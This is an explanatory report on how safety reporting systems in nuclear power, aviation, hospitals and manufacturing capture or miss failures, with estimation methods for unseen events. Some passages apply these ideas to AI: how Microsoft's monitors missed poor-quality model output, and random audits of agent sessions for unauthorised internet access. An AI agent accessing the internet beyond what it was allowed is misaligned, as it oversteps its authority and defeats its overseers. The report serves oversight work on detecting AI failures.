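The reports then go through the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which ranks events by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that analysts use a computer model of risk at each plant. The model contains chains of failures that end in core damage, with a probability for every link. The analysts mark the parts that failed in the event as failed in the model, then recalculate the probability of core damage.

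Take an invented plant that loses its outside power supply. Core damage then requires four more failures: diesel generator A does not start (1 in 50), generator B does not start (1 in 50), a steam-driven pump fails (1 in 20), and the crew does not restore power in time (1 in 10). If these are independent, the chance of core damage is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

or two in a million. Now suppose that the power really did fail one night and generator A did not start. Generator B worked, and nothing else happened. The analysts replace the first 0.02 with 1:

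1 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 × 10⁻⁴

This is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would end in core damage. The night ended safely, but the calculated probability was one in 10,000.

Sometimes equipment is broken for months and nothing happens to call on it. For these cases the analysts calculate how much the fault added to the risk while it lasted, which is roughly

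added probability = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

If a broken generator raises the yearly risk from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and stays broken for three months, it adds a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC calls such a fault a precursor if the added risk is at least 10⁻⁶. It classes any event as important at 10⁻⁴ or above and significant at 10⁻³ or above, and it reports significant events to Congress.

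*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports that operators submitted in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. After an NRC inspection finding, they added a tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana for which the operator had issued no event report.

An event can count as a precursor even when its figure is lower than that of an event that doesn't count, because events that disturb a running reactor can have a higher threshold, based on a standard type of shutdown at the same plant. Waterford also had a transformer fire that March. The reactor shut down automatically, part of the plant's safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator, and operators had to reduce the water flow to the steam generators by hand. The event came out at 6 × 10⁻⁶, below the threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵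 for Waterford, so it did not count as a precursor. A relief valve at the South Texas plant, which the analysts treated as out of order for a year, did count, with a preliminary figure of only 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Ranking precursors by probability shows where the risk lies much better than counting them does. Hunter lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Because reporting is mandatory, the NRC can also calculate how often precursors occur and test for trends, which NASA cannot do with ASRS reports.

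The weakness is that the probability comes from the design model, so a strange event on a path missing from that model will get a low probability. Hunter reports that the programme found no new ways for components to fail. That may well be true of plants that engineers have studied for decades, but a method that sorts events by already known failures would also be expected to find none. However, the NRC lists improving its plant models among the programme's aims, so an analyst who notices a missing path has a way to report it.

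### Stopping work at once

When a fault is spreading, sixty days, or even five, is too long to wait. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord beside the line, or in newer plants presses a button. This lights up the worker's station on an overhead board called an *andon*, from a Japanese word for a lantern, and a team leader comes over. The line keeps moving at first. The leader cancels the signal if they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the station, and otherwise the line stops.

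The worker can pull the cord without permission, a form or an explanation. A sense that "this door feels wrong" is reason enough, so the cord is useful for failures nobody has listed. Stopping the line loses production, but carrying on can let a fault affect more cars. On a line that builds a car a minute, a two-minute stop means two fewer cars, while a badly set tool that nobody mentions for an hour affects 60.

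The British management theorist Stafford Beer gave a general account of such alarms in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). Each level of an organisation summarises ordinary reports before passing them up. Beer argued that an organisation also needs signals that skip the levels in between, which he called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Whoever receives one learns little more than that something is going very badly or very well, and has to find out why.

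In the early 1970s Beer helped the Chilean government design Cybersyn, a network to monitor state-owned factories. Software would look for unusual changes in each factory's daily figures and warn the factory's own managers first. If they did not solve the problem within an agreed time, the warning would go up to the next level.

An andon signal goes to the nearest leader, so unlike the signal Beer described, it doesn't skip levels. But both designs have a timer, and in both, an unanswered alarm counts as an unsolved problem. The warnings about Davis-Besse had no timer, so one manager after another could leave them unanswered while the plants kept running.

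This works only if stopping is safe. Stopping a car assembly line harms nobody, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and at Three Mile Island, cutting back the emergency pumps ruined the core. The cord also doesn't help other factories by itself. If the team leader fixes the door and nobody asks why it went wrong, the fix helps only that one car.

### Comparing the four designs

Wei and Heim used research on AI and on nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and dams, to derive seven dimensions for describing reporting systems. They classified the ASRS and ASAP as learning systems and the NRC's mandatory reports as an accountability system. The table applies their dimensions to all four designs, including the andon cord, which they did not study. "Confidential" means that only a few trusted people know who made the report, and "anonymous" means that nobody but the reporter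 knows.

| Dimension | ASRS | ASAP | Nuclear event reports and precursor analysis | Andon cord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning | Accountability, with learning added by the precursor analysis | Learning and containing the fault |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone in aviation to NASA | Airline staff to a committee of company, union and FAA | Plant operator to the NRC | Line worker to team leader |
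| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Mainly safety | Quality and safety |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses; accidents go elsewhere | Safety concerns and events, including violations | Listed events, from broken equipment to accidents | Faults caught at the station |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory | Part of the job |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential | Open | Open |
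| Action afterwards | Alerts, public database, research | Investigation, retraining, advice to the company | Publication, risk ranking, possible penalties | Immediate help, then a stop |

Classing the nuclear reports under accountability oversimplifies them. NRC training material lists their purposes as helping with emergencies and feeding experience back into the plants, and Wei and Heim acknowledge that real systems may mix the two goals. Their framework also has no dimension for speed, which is the andon cord's main advantage.

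An organisation that wants to hear about failures nobody has thought of needs an open question, a low threshold for reporting and protection for those who report, as in the ASRS. To find out how often a known failure happens, it needs a precise definition and a duty to report. A company that already receives good reports but seldom acts on them would gain more from a committee like ASAP's, which tracks each recommendation until it is answered.

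### Why learning and accountability pull apart

Few systems serve both goals, according to Wei and Heim, because the goals often call for opposite designs. To hold the captain responsible for her wrong turn, an agency would need her name, a record it could use as evidence, and the power to punish her. She is most likely to give a full account to an agency that removes her name, destroys the original report and cannot punish anyone. If an agency used her report to fine her, other captains would have a reason to keep quiet.

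The goals also conflict over definitions. An agency can fairly punish a company for not reporting only if the law defines exactly what the company had to report, and whoever writes that law works from a design model. Wei and Heim describe US state laws on data breaches that exempted encrypted data, presumably because a thief could not read it. Companies did not report breaches in which thieves also stole the encryption key. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

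Mandatory reporting still has advantages over voluntary reporting. The same study found that mandatory reporting of security incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. Voluntary systems also depend on companies agreeing to join. NASA runs a close copy of the ASRS for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

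Voluntary reporting is usually kept separate from enforcement. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff, alongside its powers to investigate and punish. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) combines the two in one committee, but it depends on the FAA's member keeping to strict limits on what the agency may do with a report.

Separate reporting systems make it harder to combine reports of the same event. NASA may have a captain's account without her name while the FAA has a controller's complaint about the same incident with her name on it, and NASA is not allowed to help the FAA match them. In US cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 federal agencies, which makes the data difficult to combine.

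## How much do reporting channels miss, and can the missing part be estimated?

NASA doesn't know what share of wrong turns pilots report, because nobody counts wrong turns except through those reports. Measuring a channel's capture rate, the share of events of a given kind that it records, requires a second, more thorough search for the same events. Most of the good measurements come from medicine, where records document much of what happens to a patient and researchers can review them later.

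### What hospitals know about the harm they cause

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made such a search twice. Its reviewers read the records of a random national sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, to find harm caused by medical care. The office then asked each hospital whether its own systems contained those events.

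HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) gave the results of the first search. Reviewers had found 302 harm events among 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Hospitals provided information on 293 of these events and had recorded 40, or 14%. All 189 hospitals that replied had an incident reporting system. The definition of harm included events that better care might not have prevented, so the unrecorded 86% were not all mistakes.

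Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of the 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at one moment and everyone knows what to call it, while an infection develops over days. Staff had also reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed a patient or left one permanently disabled.

HHS OIG asked the hospitals why these events were missing. For 62% of all the events in the sample, administrators thought that staff had probably not considered the event reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of types that staff usually do report. If staff had reported all of those too, the capture rate would have been only 38%. Most of the missing events therefore went unreported because staff did not recognise them as reportable, and so had no reason to consider whether to speak up.

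The office repeated the search with 770 patients from October 2018 and published the result in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals gave answers about 266 events and had definitely captured 94 of them, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the office could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

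That is well above 14%, but the first study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the second also counted those captured by any other surveillance the hospital had. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Some of the improvement may have come from hospitals searching their own records more, and staff may have reported little more than before. The main reason for missing an event had not changed much. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm.

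Hospitals failed to report some events even when the law required it. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but hospitals had reported five. In one case, staff believed that a patient had arrived with an infection that had in fact developed more than three days after admission. Since hospitals cannot report events they never captured, the share of all legally reportable events that reached the authorities was presumably even lower.

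### Lower figures from other studies

Staff reports did even worse in a study by Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. The study covered 795 patient records from October 2004 at three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched each record for clues of harm, such as a dose of an antidote or a sudden order to stop a drug. They then looked more closely at each clue, and a doctor had to approve the finding. They found 354 cases of harm. An automatic check of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge added 35, and voluntary reports added 4, or 1% of the 393 cases found.

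The 1% figure for voluntary reports may be too low. The three counts add up to exactly 393, as if no two methods had found the same event. That would be surprising, because in a more detailed check at one of the hospitals, the record review identified 95% of the harmed patients. If the researchers credited each event to a single method, staff may have reported more than four. But voluntary reports identified none of the harmed patients in that check, so their true share at that hospital was tiny. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the record review method, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

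Drug regulators depend on similar voluntary reports, which doctors can send to a regional or national system when a patient reacts badly to a medicine. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared such reports with a more intensive search for reactions. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

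A figure like this is an unreliable way to correct the official count, because a capture rate from one place and one kind of event is a poor guide to another. If doctors report 6% of reactions, 100 reports imply about 1,700 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so the same 100 reports could imply anything from about 560 to 5,000.

All these studies looked for harm. A reviewer using their methods would not flag the record of the child who nearly received 660 milligrams, because the nurse gave the right dose and the child was fine. Capture rates for near misses are therefore mostly unknown. They may well be lower than those for harm, since a near miss gives staff even less reason to think there is anything to report. Near misses are also poorly tracked in AI, where Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them.

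### What monitors missed in AI services

The best evidence on AI comes from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's GPT models and other generative AI for business customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024 and found hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI, though company policy barred publishing exact numbers. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors raised the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents.

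Many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for ordinary cloud software. One raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. This detects crashed servers and expired passwords, but not fluent, useless answers from the AI model, because those calls succeed. Users often had to report such failures themselves. Among the most severe incidents, which the researchers studied in more detail, 14.5% involved invalid output. Most of these were poor-quality answers, and the rest were faults in the filters meant to block harmful content and let everything else through. Some causes were quite ordinary, such as faulty graphics chips that made a model produce gibberish.

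The AI services also had less varied monitoring. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported, Chen and colleagues counted about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 in other services. This is partly because the AI services were new, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Microsoft has had time to improve the monitors since early 2024, so the 38.3% figure may not hold today.

The monitors caught 61.7% of recorded incidents but a smaller share of all incidents, because the database contains only those that a person or a monitor noticed. If there were 50 unnoticed incidents for every 100 in the database, the monitors would have caught 41% of the total. The researchers had no equivalent of the medical record in which to search for unnoticed incidents.

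### When more reports are good news

As with NASA's totals, a rise in reports may only mean that people are reporting more, and it can happen even while errors fall. If a hospital halved its medication errors from 400 a year to 200, but staff became more willing to report and the share of errors they reported rose from 10% to 30%, reports would increase from 40 to 60, and a board that saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that the hospital had become more dangerous.

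In the two federal studies, reviewers found almost the same number of harm events in samples of similar size, 302 in 2008 and 299 in 2018, but the number of these events that hospitals had captured rose from 40 to at least 94. Anyone relying on the hospitals' figures would have thought that harm had more than doubled, though part of the rise reflects the second study's broader question.

In the classic study of this problem, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital teams with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. She surveyed staff in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Separately, medical investigators spent six months looking for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, with more in the better-led units.

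Edmondson ranked the units by how well their nurse managers coached staff and by their rate of detected errors. The two rankings were strongly correlated, at 0.74, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 would mean no relationship. She concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report their errors.

The best support for this comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which could easily be due to chance, for those that chart review had also found. If good managers caused more mistakes, the extra mistakes should have shown up in the charts as well. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking also largely matched the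 error rates.

The study covered just eight units, and only 55% of the staff answered the survey. Edmondson also accepted that her data could not separate the errors that staff made from those that investigators detected, so the better-led units may have made fewer errors, more, or about the same number. The study does show that ranking teams by their error reports would be a mistake, because a hospital that did so might punish the managers whose staff were most honest with them.

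To know whether safety has changed, a manager needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a monthly review of 50 randomly chosen charts, done the same way each time. If reports double but the sample shows no more harm than before, reporting has probably improved.

### Estimating the events that nobody found

Even a careful record review misses some events, but the overlap between two incomplete searches can indicate how many events both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

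Suppose staff at a hospital report 40 events in a year. Reviewers then search the records without looking at the reports and find 60 events, 12 of which staff had also reported.

| | Found by record review | Missed by record review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by staff | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not reported by staff | 48 | ? | ? |
| Total | 60 | ? | ? |

Staff reported 12 of the 60 events that the reviewers found, or 20%. If they were equally likely to report the events that the reviewers missed, their 40 reports are 20% of all the events. The total is therefore 200. In general,

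N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where N is the total number of events, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found, and m is the number that both found. Here that is 40 × 60 / 12 = 200. The two searches found 88 different events between them (40 + 60 − 12), so another 112 are missing from both.

A small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. With 8 shared events the estimate would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size, and a standard 95% range for this example runs from roughly 120 to 265. Poor matching can also distort the estimate. If a clerk fails to notice that four of the reports describe events that the reviewers also found, the estimate rises from 200 to 300, although the number of events on the wards has not changed. Matching is especially hard when a system removes names, dates and places to protect the people who report,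 as NASA does.

A worse problem is that the two searches have to be independent, meaning that an event's chance of turning up in one does not depend on whether it turned up in the other. In practice, a dramatic event is more likely to appear in both. The method also estimates only the events that each search had some chance of finding. If the hospital had another 200 events that left no mark in the records and that staff did not recognise as harm, the figures in the table would be the same and the estimate would still be 200, although the true number would be 400.

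Searches that use the same information are the least independent. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, two teams at a Swedish university hospital reviewed the same 350 orthopaedic admissions using different methods and found 160 distinct events between them. The comparison is useful for choosing a method, but it would be a bad basis for estimating all the harm on the ward, because neither team could find what nobody had written down. Patient interviews would make a better second search.

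Dependence can also push the estimate too high. If a hospital sends its reviewers mainly to wards that file few reports, the reviews and reports will have few events in common, which inflates the estimated total. With three or more sources, statisticians can check whether some pairs overlap more than they would if they were independent, and adjust for it. However many sources they use, the estimate will still leave out events that all of them are bound to miss.

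An AI company could use user complaints and monitor alerts as its two searches. It would have to record every source that detected an incident, not just the first. Microsoft's published figures assign each incident to either a person or a monitor, so outsiders can't calculate the overlap. Even with complete records, the estimate would probably be too low, because users and monitors both tend to catch obvious failures such as outages and may both miss a plausible wrong answer.

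### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Capture-recapture estimates how many events are missing, but a designer may care more about whether the missing events include kinds of failure that nobody has seen. The existing reports probably cover most of the kinds people will report if nearly every new report describes a familiar one, but not if new kinds keep arriving.

The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to measure this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War. It needs only the number of reports and the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Take a file of 500 reports in which 25 kinds of failure appear once each and all the others appear at least twice. Shuffle the reports and look at the last one. It will be of a kind that is absent from the other 499 only if it is one of those 25, and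 the chance of that is 25 in 500. The next report to arrive will be in almost the same position, with 500 reports before it instead of 499. So

P(next report is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / n = 25 / 500 = 5%

where n is the number of reports and N₁ the number of kinds that appear once. With a file of this size, the estimate has a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

A safety office can use the result to decide how closely to read incoming reports. At 5%, about five of the next 100 reports will describe something new, and software that sorts reports into existing categories will probably misfile them. At 0.1%, the office could reasonably rely more on the software.

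The estimate depends on how the office defines a kind of failure. One nurse may report a scale that showed pounds, and another may report a weight copied from the wrong patient's chart. If the office files these as two kinds, each appears once. If it files both under "wrong weight", that kind appears twice and the estimate falls. The estimate can range from zero, when categories are so broad that no kind appears only once, to 100%, when they are so narrow that every report is its own kind. The office should choose categories before seeing the estimate, and the most useful ones group failures that the same design change would fix.

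Categories for AI incidents go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". An office using such a scheme would see one large, familiar category and conclude that nothing new was happening. The researchers also list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The answer affects the estimate, because a kind of failure recorded only once looks rare even if it has happened a thousand times.

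There is also a difference between the next report and the next failure. Kinds of failure that nobody ever reports cannot appear in the file even once, so they have no effect on the 5%. Suppose that half of all failures are of such kinds, and that people report the other half more or less evenly. The chance that the next failure is of a kind missing from the file is then

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 52.5%

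and nothing in the file would distinguish this hospital from one where staff report every kind. The hospital studies suggest that this is a practical concern, since staff reported all the falls and almost none of the catheter events.

The estimate also assumes that future reports will come from the same mix of failures as past ones. Replacing an AI model changes that mix immediately. A company might estimate from 500 reports about its old model that 5% of future reports will describe failures not yet on file, then find that 10 of the first 50 reports about the new model, or 20%, do so. Starting a new file with each release keeps the two sets of reports separate, but the company then has very few reports during the first weeks, when it most needs a good estimate. New users and new uses can also change the mix, even if the model stays the same.

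### How car makers deal with the unknown

Engineers who work on self-driving cars face the same problem. The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that do something dangerous although no part has broken, such as when a working camera fails to recognise a lorry lying on its side. It sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can list the known unsafe situations, then design and test against each one. Because they can't list the unknown unsafe ones, the standard calls for varied and partly random testing to find them, evidence that the remaining risk is below a target, and continued monitoring once the cars are on the road.

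Showing that the risk of death is low takes a great deal of driving. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers in the United States. After a major change to the software, the company can no longer be sure that the earlier miles count.

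Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may never make a self-driving car safe enough if most of the risk comes from a huge number of different surprises that are each extremely rare.

Two invented fleets show why. Both initially meet a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise as soon as they see it. The first fleet faces 10 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100,000 miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every billion miles. After a million miles, the engineers have almost certainly fixed all 10 kinds in the first fleet. In the second, they have fixed about 100 kinds, which lowers the risk by about 0.1%.

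When engineers fix each kind of failure immediately, every kind in the file appears exactly once, and Good's formula gives 100% for both fleets. The number of new kinds per mile, however, drops to zero in the first fleet and hardly changes in the second. An organisation that fixes problems quickly should therefore divide the number of new kinds of failure by the amount of use, such as miles driven or sessions with an AI agent. A fall in this rate is encouraging only if people are reporting as readily as before.

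Random checks do not depend on that condition. A company could pick sessions with its AI agents at random and have someone read them closely, whether or not anybody had complained. By the same arithmetic as for the cars, if more than 1 in 1,000 sessions involved unauthorised internet access, a check of 3,000 sessions would have at least a 95% chance of finding a case, provided that the readers could recognise the behaviour. Even if the check found none, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly a thousand cases a day on a service with a million daily sessions.

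## Why do people and companies stay silent, and what makes them report?

Hospital staff left most harm unreported because they did not recognise it as reportable, and protecting them from punishment would not have changed that. People who do recognise an event as reportable then choose whether to report it. Companies can also choose not to look for failures, and so avoid learning about them.

### What stops individuals

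Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, drew on his work as a director at Denmark's aviation regulator to list what influences whether people report. They consider what they will gain from reporting and what might happen to them if they do. They also have to know that the system exists, and it has to be easy to use.

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans et al., 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at South Australian hospitals. The barrier they cited most often was a lack of feedback, named by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. Only 43% of the doctors knew how to get a report form, compared with 88% of the nurses. The survey could only record reasons people were willing to give, and a doctor may find it easier to complain about feedback than to admit fear.

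Even people who are safe from punishment may not report if it takes too much effort or seems futile. Suppose an air traffic controller would give ten hours of her own time to have a confusing procedure fixed, but thinks that only one report in 50 leads to a fix. A report is then worth 12 minutes of her time, so she won't file it if the form takes 20. This calculation leaves out duty, which also leads people to report, but their sense of duty weakens if nothing ever happens. In Danish healthcare, staff, patients and relatives had all become used to reporting when the Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* concluded that the system was too bureaucratic and that too little effort went into acting on the reports.

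### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Danish aviation is the best-known case of a country trying to remove the fear of reporting. Pilots and airlines had long sent reports to the regulator, but in 1997 the freedom of information act forced the regulator to disclose their contents. Operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. According to Christensen, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

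Controllers, meanwhile, were keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which they had let two aircraft get too close. In 2000 the chairman of their association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament unanimously changed the law, and the new system started in August 2001.

Danish law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report certain events, and the state can fine anyone who does not. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline people for what they report within 72 hours. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists exceptions for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. Breaching the confidentiality of a report is an offence. The protection covers only people who report, so a controller who stays silent about her own mistake risks punishment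 if a pilot reports it.

Reported losses of separation roughly tripled, from 15 the previous year to between 40 and 50, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). If losses of separation happened equally often in both years, controllers had previously been reporting no more than about a third of them. People often quote a much larger rise from the same document, from 15 air traffic reports a year to 980. Because the old total matches the number of reported losses of separation, it seems to have consisted entirely of them, while the 980 included many smaller events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

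The regulator's figures are similar. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) counts 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic, and says that pilots' reports of operational events had risen by more than 75%. The increase lasted, and by March 2007 the regulator had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year.

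Immunity was not the only change that could have increased reporting. Reporting also became compulsory, and the list of reportable events grew. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, briefed its controllers at length, let them file electronically and set up a department with six investigators. The investigators acknowledge each report, tell the reporter what they concluded and discuss cases with all controllers twice a year. Because Denmark reduced the fear, the effort and the sense of futility together, it is impossible to tell from the number of reports which reduction mattered most.

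### When enforcement uses the data

The drop in reports in 1998 is better evidence about fear, because it followed one known change and nobody had added or removed a duty to report. It also suggests that publicity alone can stop people from reporting.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw another airliner being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed the prosecution for a 50% fall in reporting. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions, so it was not a neutral source. FlightGlobal later quoted a Eurocontrol director who attributed Europe's poor reporting rates to a lack of legal protection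 in most countries.

The organisational researcher Michal Tamuz studied how US aviation agencies learn about danger and found that when a regulator uses safety data for enforcement, people stop supplying it. The regulator may gain a few convictions, but it learns less about other dangers.

### Where a just culture draws the line

No country has promised immunity for everything. The psychologist James Reason argued that a "no-blame" culture fails because it ignores people who knowingly and repeatedly do dangerous things. He proposed a just culture, in which people trust that they can report safely but also know which behaviour is unacceptable.

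Reason's test for an unsafe act is a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Had they taken drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a procedure that was clear and workable? Would a colleague with the same training have done the same in their place? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? The fourth question is the substitution test, and if the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless.

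The nurse who typed 44 into the kilogram field would pass, since most of her colleagues would also have read the number off the scale. A second nurse notices that the scale shows pounds and knows that the software expects kilograms, but types the number in anyway because she is busy. She is reckless, because she consciously takes an unjustified risk. A third nurse has been trained to check the unit but forgets. She is negligent if a reasonable nurse would have remembered, even though she was unaware of any risk.

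Experts disagree about whether to punish negligence. The American Law Institute's model criminal code defends doing so on the ground that the threat of punishment gives people a reason to take care. Legal scholars have replied that someone who doesn't know she is taking a risk is not to blame and cannot be deterred. The safety consultant David Marx, whose scheme the Global Aviation Information Network treats as the basis of a just culture, would discipline a reckless nurse but not a negligent one. Reason's questions allow for blaming the negligent nurse too, if nothing in her training or working conditions explains the lapse.

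Both schemes judge conduct rather than results. The first nurse did the same thing whether or not a colleague caught the dose. Aviation laws follow this principle only partly, because the Danish and American protections exclude accidents.

Reason wrote that aviation organisations using such tests judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, so people can report most unsafe acts without fear. This reassures people only if they can tell before reporting whether their own act would be judged culpable. A controller who cannot tell faces a one-in-ten chance of losing her job, which is a good reason to say nothing.

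The safety researcher Sidney Dekker doubts that a line between reasonable and reckless conduct exists before somebody draws it. The person who draws it usually knows how the event ended and may be the manager responsible for the faulty procedure, so for Dekker the important question is who decides. He also argues that punishing a culprit lets an organisation keep its beliefs about how its system works, while learning requires it to change them. Laursen (2026) still teaches this contrast to aviation investigators in *How to set up a reporting system*. Denmark's practice partly addresses Dekker's concern about who decides, because only Naviair's incident investigators, most of whom still work as controllers, know who filed a report. They give management the name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence.

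### Companies can also choose not to look

While an air traffic controller who lets two aircraft get too close usually knows it, a company may not know that its product or factory has a problem until it pays somebody to find out. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery, discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air, and told the state. Without the review, the state would never have known about the violation, but it sought more than $1 million in fines.

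A small model shows when looking pays. A company's product has a hidden failure with probability *q*. A search that would find it costs *c*, and a repair costs *r*. If the company does not search, outsiders discover the failure with probability *d*, and the company then loses *F*. If it searches and finds the failure, it repairs it, reports it and pays a penalty *s*. The expected costs are

not searching: q × d × F

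searching: c + q × (r + s)

The company searches only if the second is smaller, which means

s < dF − r − c/q

Suppose *q* = 0.2, *c* = 1, *r* = 3, *d* = 0.3 and *F* = 30, with money in millions of dollars. Leaving a failure alone costs the company 9 on average (0.3 × 30). Repairing it costs 3, and finding it costs 5 because the company pays for five searches for each failure it finds. The company will therefore search only if the penalty for reporting is below $1 million (9 − 3 − 5 = 1), even though being caught would cost it $30 million.

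| Change to the example | Highest penalty at which searching pays |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A search costs 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Outsiders discover half of failures | 7 |
| Outsiders discover a fifth of failures | −2 |
| The failure has a 10% chance of existing | −4 |

A negative number means that even complete forgiveness would not persuade the company to search, and somebody would have to pay it to do so. The number is often negative for unanticipated failures because they seem unlikely to the company, outsiders may not recognise them, and a search is expensive when nobody knows what to look for.

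The model's ideas come from law and economics. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identified two advantages of letting offenders report themselves. The authority saves the cost of catching them, and they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. In their analysis, offenders already know what they have done. If the company in the example already knew about the failure and had nothing to repair, it would report at any penalty below 9. The costs of searching and repairing lower that limit to 1.

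Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman (1997) studied companies that monitor their employees and uncover offences for which the company itself is liable. They considered basing the penalty on how well a company had monitored, and described the practical difficulties.

Pfaff and Sanchirico added that searching makes a company easier to catch, because it leaves documents behind. Suppose a leak does 10 of harm and costs 4 to stop. The regulator detects half of the leaks that companies have investigated but only 30% of the others. If the fine is 20, a company that leaves its leak running faces an expected fine of 10, equal to the harm, if it has investigated, but only 6 if it has not. Finding and stopping the leak is therefore worth 6 to society (10 − 4) but only 2 to the company (6 − 4), so some companies will not look. If stopping the leak cost 15, it would be better to leave it, but having looked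 would still raise the company's expected fine from 6 to 10.

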